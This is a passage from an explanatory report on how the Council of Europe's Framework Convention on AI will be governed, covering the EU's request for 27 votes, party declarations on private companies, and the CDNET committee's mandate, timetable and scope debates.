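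National bodies carry out closer supervision. Each party must set up or designate at least one to oversee compliance, and must give it the powers, expertise and resources it needs. A government can use existing institutions, such as a data protection authority, an equality body or a national human rights institution. If there are several, it must encourage them to cooperate. These bodies must act independently and impartially, but according to the explanatory report this means functional independence, and they may sit inside a government department. A person harmed by an AI system would probably get more help from a strong national body than from the Conference, which deals with governments.

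### The argument over 27 votes

The Convention does not specify how many votes each party has or what majority the Conference needs for a decision. The rules of procedure will have to settle both, and the parties must adopt them by consensus. The explanatory report defines consensus as a decision without a formal vote and without sustained objection, so a single party that keeps objecting could hold up the rules. The Convention provides no fallback if the parties miss the twelve-month deadline for adopting them.

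The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) approved the Convention and set the aim of obtaining 27 votes for the Union, one for each member State.

The request follows from the decision that only the Union should join. The EU AI Act and related laws already regulate most of what the Convention covers, so the governments concluded that joining it could affect common EU rules. Under the EU's treaties, that gives the Union the exclusive right to conclude the agreement. But if each party had one vote, the 27 EU countries would share a single vote, the same number San Marino would have. The governments want a number of votes that reflects the EU's weight in the Council of Europe and lets it defend its interests.

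The European Commission would cast the 27 votes after coordinating with the member States, and would invite each of them to send a representative with its delegation. The governments told the Commission not to take positions on national security in the Conference.

Other parties might object because the EU could outvote all of them together. With the minimum five parties, it would have 27 of 31 votes. If all 21 current signatories ratified, it would have 27 of 47, or 57%, which is still enough to win any simple majority vote alone. With one vote per party, its share would be one in five at first and one in 21 if all 21 ratified. Neither result looks fair to everyone, but the parties have ways to soften them. With all 21 signatories and a two-thirds majority rule, for example, the EU would need the votes of five other parties. The parties could also require consensus for the most important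 decisions, such as recommendations on interpretation.

Under the Istanbul Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty on violence against women, each party has one vote, and the EU has its own vote in addition to those of its member States that are parties, according to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2025)67* (2025).

If the EU cannot get 27 votes, the Commission should propose that its member States be allowed to join the Convention alongside the Union. This would weaken the position of anyone who wants to refuse the EU those votes, since the 27 States could eventually become additional parties and would presumably vote together. But the threat would take time to carry out, because the EU would have to authorise its members to join and each of them would then have to ratify. It is also unlikely to help the Convention reach five ratifications, because formal negotiations on the rules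 begin only once the treaty is in force.

Non-EU governments do not appear to have replied publicly to the EU's request. The draft report of the April plenary, which ended four days before the EU adopted its decision, records no discussion of votes. The dispute could encourage or discourage ratification. A government that wants a say in the rules has a reason to join early, since only parties take part in the consensus. But if it fears that the EU alone could outvote the other parties, it might prefer to wait until it sees the rules.

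### Private companies and what the Conference can review

Civil society groups have shown more interest in how the Convention covers private companies than in votes. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a non-profit and CDNET observer, has urged governments to ratify and to commit to covering the private sector fully, according to the online encyclopedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, whose members come from national parliaments, criticised the draft treaty for treating public bodies and companies unequally. It asked member States to apply all the obligations to companies when ratifying the treaty, according to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*.

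Article 3(1)(b) lets each party choose how to cover companies that are not acting for public authorities. The party can either apply the Convention's main obligations (Chapters II to VI) to them or take "other appropriate measures" consistent with the Convention's purpose. It has to declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change it at any time.

The Dutch database showed three declarations in October 2026:

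- **Norway** will apply Chapters II to VI to private companies. Its declaration is a single sentence without qualifications.
- **The EU** will apply the same chapters to companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in the EU, but through the AI Act. Other EU laws may also contribute.
- **Ukraine** will take other appropriate measures, which its declaration does not describe.

Bosnia and Herzegovina ratified a few days later, but the Treaty Office's notice does not state which option the country chose. Most other signatories have not yet declared their choice and can wait until they ratify.

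The choice affects what the Conference can check. For example, a private employer might use an AI system to reject job applicants. If Norway ratifies, the Conference could use the relevant articles to check whether rejected applicants get enough information to contest the decision and can complain to an authority, and whether the employer has to document the system's risks. If Ukraine ratifies on the basis of its present declaration, it might point to employment law or an industry code instead. The Conference would first have to decide whether those measures were adequate, and the treaty provides only a general purpose to judge them against.

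For the EU, the main issue will be whether the AI Act does everything that Chapters II to VI require. The Act sets detailed requirements for some AI systems and few for others. The Convention's principles apply more broadly, although parties can adjust their measures to the risk. The EU says it will implement the Convention "exclusively" through the Act and other EU law. The Conference could still find a gap, because the Convention expressly allows it to examine the effects of declarations. But the EU would have 27 votes, enough to defeat such a finding in any simple majority vote.

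These differences will also make it harder to design a common reporting format. If the questions follow the Convention article by article, they will suit Norway but miss much of what a country like Ukraine may want to report. Broader questions would fit both, but would make it easier for a government to describe its policies without showing that they protect anyone. One solution would be to ask every party how the same few cases, such as that of the rejected job applicant, would be decided under its law.

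## Choosing further instruments and the technologies to cover

The Framework Convention consists mostly of general principles, and governments may decide that some uses of AI, or some other technologies, need specific rules. The CDNET can propose such rules, but the Ministers' Deputies have not asked it to draft any. None of its eleven deliverables is a treaty, a protocol adding to a treaty, or a non-binding recommendation from the Committee of Ministers to all 46 member governments.

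The CAI had more explicit permission to draft new instruments. Its terms for 2024–2025 mentioned "additional binding or non-binding instruments" for specific sectors, but it produced none. The CDNET has to assess governments' needs first, and may then propose new standards. The practical difference is modest because the Committee of Ministers makes the final decision under both mandates. But the CDNET can look beyond AI, and it could also conclude that no new text is necessary.

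### From study to instrument

Three of the CDNET's deliverables could help prepare for a new instrument. The Council of Europe's terms of reference set the order of only two of them, requiring the mapping study to come before the strategic vision report.

| Step | Deadline | Last reported state |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping study of trends in the use of AI | 30 June 2027 | Working group met on 12 May and 23 June 2026 |
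| Stocktaking of other committees' work on AI and emerging technologies | 31 December 2027 | No separate item on the April 2026 agenda |
| Report on a strategic vision for emerging technologies | 31 December 2027 | Members discussed its scope in April 2026 |
| Committee of Ministers' decision on any new instrument | None | Nothing yet to decide |

The mapping study is meant to identify uses of AI that create particular problems for human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Its working group has met online on two afternoons, for three hours each. As of 12 November 2026, the Council of Europe's calendar lists no further meeting of the group. The only plenary scheduled before the deadline is on 6–8 April 2027. If the members do not adopt the study there, they will have to finish it in writing within twelve weeks.

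The stocktaking has a lot to cover, since the Council of Europe's own list of AI work in progress includes a 2018 ethical charter on AI in the courts, guidance on online dispute resolution and a biomedicine action plan with sections on AI. The stocktaking would be more useful before the mapping study than six months after it, because the CDNET can't identify gaps until it knows what the other committees have done. The Secretariat has partly addressed this with an internal group that collects other committees' initiatives, and the CDNET expects to use the results in the mapping study.

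If the Deputies keep to the timetable of the last budget, they will adopt the terms for 2028–2029 in November 2027, about six weeks before the strategic vision report is due. The committee would need at least a solid draft by early autumn for its conclusions to shape those terms.

Drafting is therefore unlikely to begin before January 2028, and past cases give a rough idea of how long it might take. The Council of Europe's anti-discrimination committee adopted a study on AI and equality in 2023, and the Committee of Ministers adopted a recommendation on the subject in March 2026, 26 to 38 months later. At that pace, a mapping study finished in June 2027 would lead to a recommendation between August 2029 and August 2030. A treaty would take longer. The ministers adopted the Framework Convention 28 months after the CAI began work, not counting the CAHAI's preparatory studies. If drafting began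 in January 2028 and took as long, they would adopt a treaty in May 2030, and States would still have to ratify it.

The CDNET could move faster by asking for a drafting mandate before any of the reports is ready. If it did, a short recommendation on a narrow subject might appear in 2028. The committee has a standing instruction to make proposals and must advise the Committee of Ministers each year on possible new activities. There is no public sign that it plans to ask for an early mandate, and the HUDERIA work already takes up much of its time.

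### AI alone, or other technologies too

The committee's name refers to new and emerging digital technologies, but its members have not agreed on what that means. In April 2026 they discussed whether to deal with AI exclusively or to include other technologies, and the Council of Europe's draft report describes this as a point for the committee itself to determine. The areas of particular interest were:

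- quantum technologies and data security
- new applications of AI, and its integration into other products
- neurotechnology, meaning devices that record or alter brain activity
- online hate speech, especially where it concerns children
- AI companions, which are chatbots designed for friendship or other personal relationships
- the convergence of AI with other technologies
- robotics and autonomous tools

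Most of these are either uses of AI or closely tied to it. Online hate speech is a social problem rather than a technology. Only quantum technologies, neurotechnology and some kinds of robotics clearly go beyond AI, so the disagreement over whether to cover only AI or all technologies is probably narrower than it sounds.

The draft report does not attribute arguments to particular countries, but the mandate contains much of the case on each side. The Deputies put the CDNET in charge of intergovernmental work on new and emerging technologies in general. They also asked it for a strategic vision and a stocktaking that both go beyond AI, which it would struggle to deliver if it dealt only with AI. A broad scope could also let governments start work on brain-reading devices, or on the threat that quantum computers pose to encryption, at an earlier stage than they did on AI. The Council of Europe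 began studying a possible AI treaty in 2019, when companies and public bodies were already using AI widely.

Products also combine technologies, so a committee confined to AI might examine only part of a product. An employer could, for example, give its staff headsets that record brain signals and use AI to estimate how attentive they are. The Framework Convention could apply to the AI estimate and data protection law to the recordings, but neither was written with such a device in mind. If the headset also stimulated the brain to keep staff alert, and did so without AI, the Convention would not cover that function.

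The main argument for concentrating on AI is that the CDNET has limited capacity. It has few plenary days and already has to divide them between HUDERIA and the treaty. Governments chose its members for their knowledge of digital and AI governance, and few of them are likely to be experts on quantum computing or neuroscience. Other committees already deal with biomedicine, data protection and cybercrime. A broad programme could duplicate their work while leaving the CDNET's own unfinished.

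This seems the stronger argument for the current mandate, at least where drafting is concerned. The mapping study is about AI by definition, so members can include neurotechnology or robotics where AI is part of the product and leave the rest to the strategic vision report. That report can recommend further work on quantum technologies without committing the committee to do it now. But this compromise postpones any real decision about breadth until the next mandate.

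The members may have discussed the question again at their October 2026 plenary, but the Council of Europe's calendar lists no outcome, so their latest known position is from the April discussion.

### Influencing texts that other bodies write

The Deputies also instructed the CDNET to guide other committees that work on digital technologies, so that the Council of Europe takes a coherent approach. The CDNET can affect instruments it does not draft, either by commenting on texts that other bodies have already adopted or by taking part while a committee is still drafting.

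The Parliamentary Assembly and the Congress of Local and Regional Authorities, which represents local and regional politicians, address recommendations to the Committee of Ministers. An expert committee's comments can't change a recommendation that has already been adopted, but they can help the ministers decide how to respond.

The CAI first did this at its last plenary, in November 2025, when the Committee of Ministers asked for its opinion on the Assembly's Recommendation 2300 (2025) on AI and migration. According to the Council of Europe's report of the meeting, the Secretariat prepared a draft limited to the CAI's field, and the members amended and adopted it. The ministers also asked the human rights committee and the office of the Special Representative on Migration and Refugees for their views. The report does not describe what the CAI requested or what the members changed, and there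 is no evidence of whether the comments affected the ministers' response.

More is public about the CDNET's comments of 23 June 2026 on a text from the Congress. In Recommendation 546 (2026), the Congress wanted the ministers to call on governments to:

- give local authorities a coherent legal framework for using AI, with enough money and training
- set up national bodies, standards or mechanisms to support the continuous auditing of local AI systems
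- help small municipalities to work together and learn from one another

The Council of Europe's *Comments on Congress of Local and Regional Authorities Recommendation 546 (2026)* (2026) are almost entirely favourable. The CDNET's main request was that support for local use of AI include encouraging as many member States as possible to sign, ratify and implement its own treaty, the Framework Convention. It also offered HUDERIA as practical guidance, including procurement guidelines it has yet to write, and welcomed a HUDERIA training event for local authorities planned for 17–19 November. It did not take up the idea of cooperation between small municipalities, which might help a town with no AI specialist more than another ratification would. No reply from the Committee of Ministers has been found, and the training event was already scheduled, so it does not count as an effect of the comments.

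A committee has a better chance of influencing a text while it is being drafted. At its May 2025 plenary, the CAI heard from Käthlin Sander, who chaired the experts preparing a recommendation on equality and AI for the Gender Equality Commission and the anti-discrimination committee. Sander stressed that the text had to be consistent with the Framework Convention, according to the Council of Europe's report of the meeting. The CAI welcomed the presentation but did not formally ask for changes.

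The ministers' deputies adopted the result on 4 March 2026, in a decision published as the Council of Europe's *Steering Committee on Anti-discrimination, Diversity and Inclusion (CDADI)* (2026). A week earlier, they had only taken note of the COBRA resources. The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2026)1 of the Committee of Ministers to member States* (2026) refers to the Framework Convention in its preamble. One paragraph calls on governments to introduce or maintain human rights risk and impact assessments before an AI system goes into use and throughout its life. These assessments have a similar purpose to HUDERIA, though the paragraph does not name it.

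In some respects the recommendation is more specific than the Convention. Under it, governments should consider letting equality bodies test AI systems for discrimination, and should start developing standards for discrimination audits. It also covers both public and private organisations, whereas the Convention lets each party choose how to treat companies. Governments could accept this more easily because the recommendation is not binding. Its references to the Convention are weak evidence of the CAI's influence, since the drafters would probably have cited the Convention anyway, as a treaty that the ministers had already adopted. According to the Council of Europe's *Equality and Artificial Intelligence*, the anti-discrimination committee, not the CDNET, will support the recommendation's use, for instance by compiling examples of good practice.

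Other committees have gone furthest in applying the Convention in the field of education. In early September 2026, at a meeting in Monaco, the Committee of Ministers adopted a recommendation on AI literacy, which the steering committee for education had approved in draft. The text is published in the Council of Europe's *Artificial Intelligence Literacy for Democratic Societies* (2026). According to Cuomo (2026), in *Council of Europe places education at the heart of response*, the recommendation puts into practice Article 20 of the Convention, on digital literacy and skills, and contains 22 guiding principles and seven operational recommendations.

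A group of 15 experts under the same education committee has a more ambitious task. The Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Committee of Experts on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) require it to work with the CDNET and propose, by 31 December 2026, the development of a legal instrument to regulate AI in education. The instrument would apply the Convention's provisions to schools and other parts of the sector. The terms require only a proposal by that date, and they leave open whether the instrument would be binding. Even so, the education committee could produce the first sectoral instrument based on the Convention well before the CDNET has finished its own studies.

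In April 2026, the CDNET appointed Dimitri Gugunava of Georgia as its representative to the education committee. It also appointed representatives to the committees on children's rights, democracy, crime and the media, and to a group drafting a text on online addictions. It named nobody for the main biomedicine committee, its most likely partner on neurotechnology, or for the data protection committee, whose work the Deputies told it to follow. The Secretariat can maintain contact with both, but the CDNET would have no member present when governments negotiate the wording of texts there.

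### The internal evaluation

The Directorate of Internal Oversight, which audits and evaluates the Council of Europe's work, has been evaluating the organisation's activities on AI since 2025. It is assessing how relevant and effective those activities are, what they add to other organisations' efforts, and how far they have helped to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The evaluation covers the Convention and HUDERIA as well as recommendations, monitoring and training by other parts of the organisation, so the findings could help the CDNET with its stocktaking.

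One of the directorate's senior evaluators leads the work, with support from outside experts on AI. According to the Council of Europe's *Directorate of Internal Oversight Annual report 2025* (2026), this costs much less than hiring a consultancy. The directorate planned to finish in the first quarter of 2026, but the Council of Europe still listed the evaluation as ongoing on 2 November and has not published any findings. The directorate completed an audit on AI in 2025, but it covered the organisation's own use of the technology, not its work for governments.

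The findings could have some influence. The directorate's evaluation of how the organisation had implemented the Reykjavík Declaration, a statement of priorities by its heads of state and government, featured in the debate on the 2026–2027 budget. Of the 129 recommendations in 16 earlier evaluations, the organisation had accepted 91% by October 2025, and it had carried out 64% of those it accepted. The AI evaluation could influence the CDNET's next mandate in the same way only if it is available before the Deputies settle the 2028–2029 budget, probably in November 2027.
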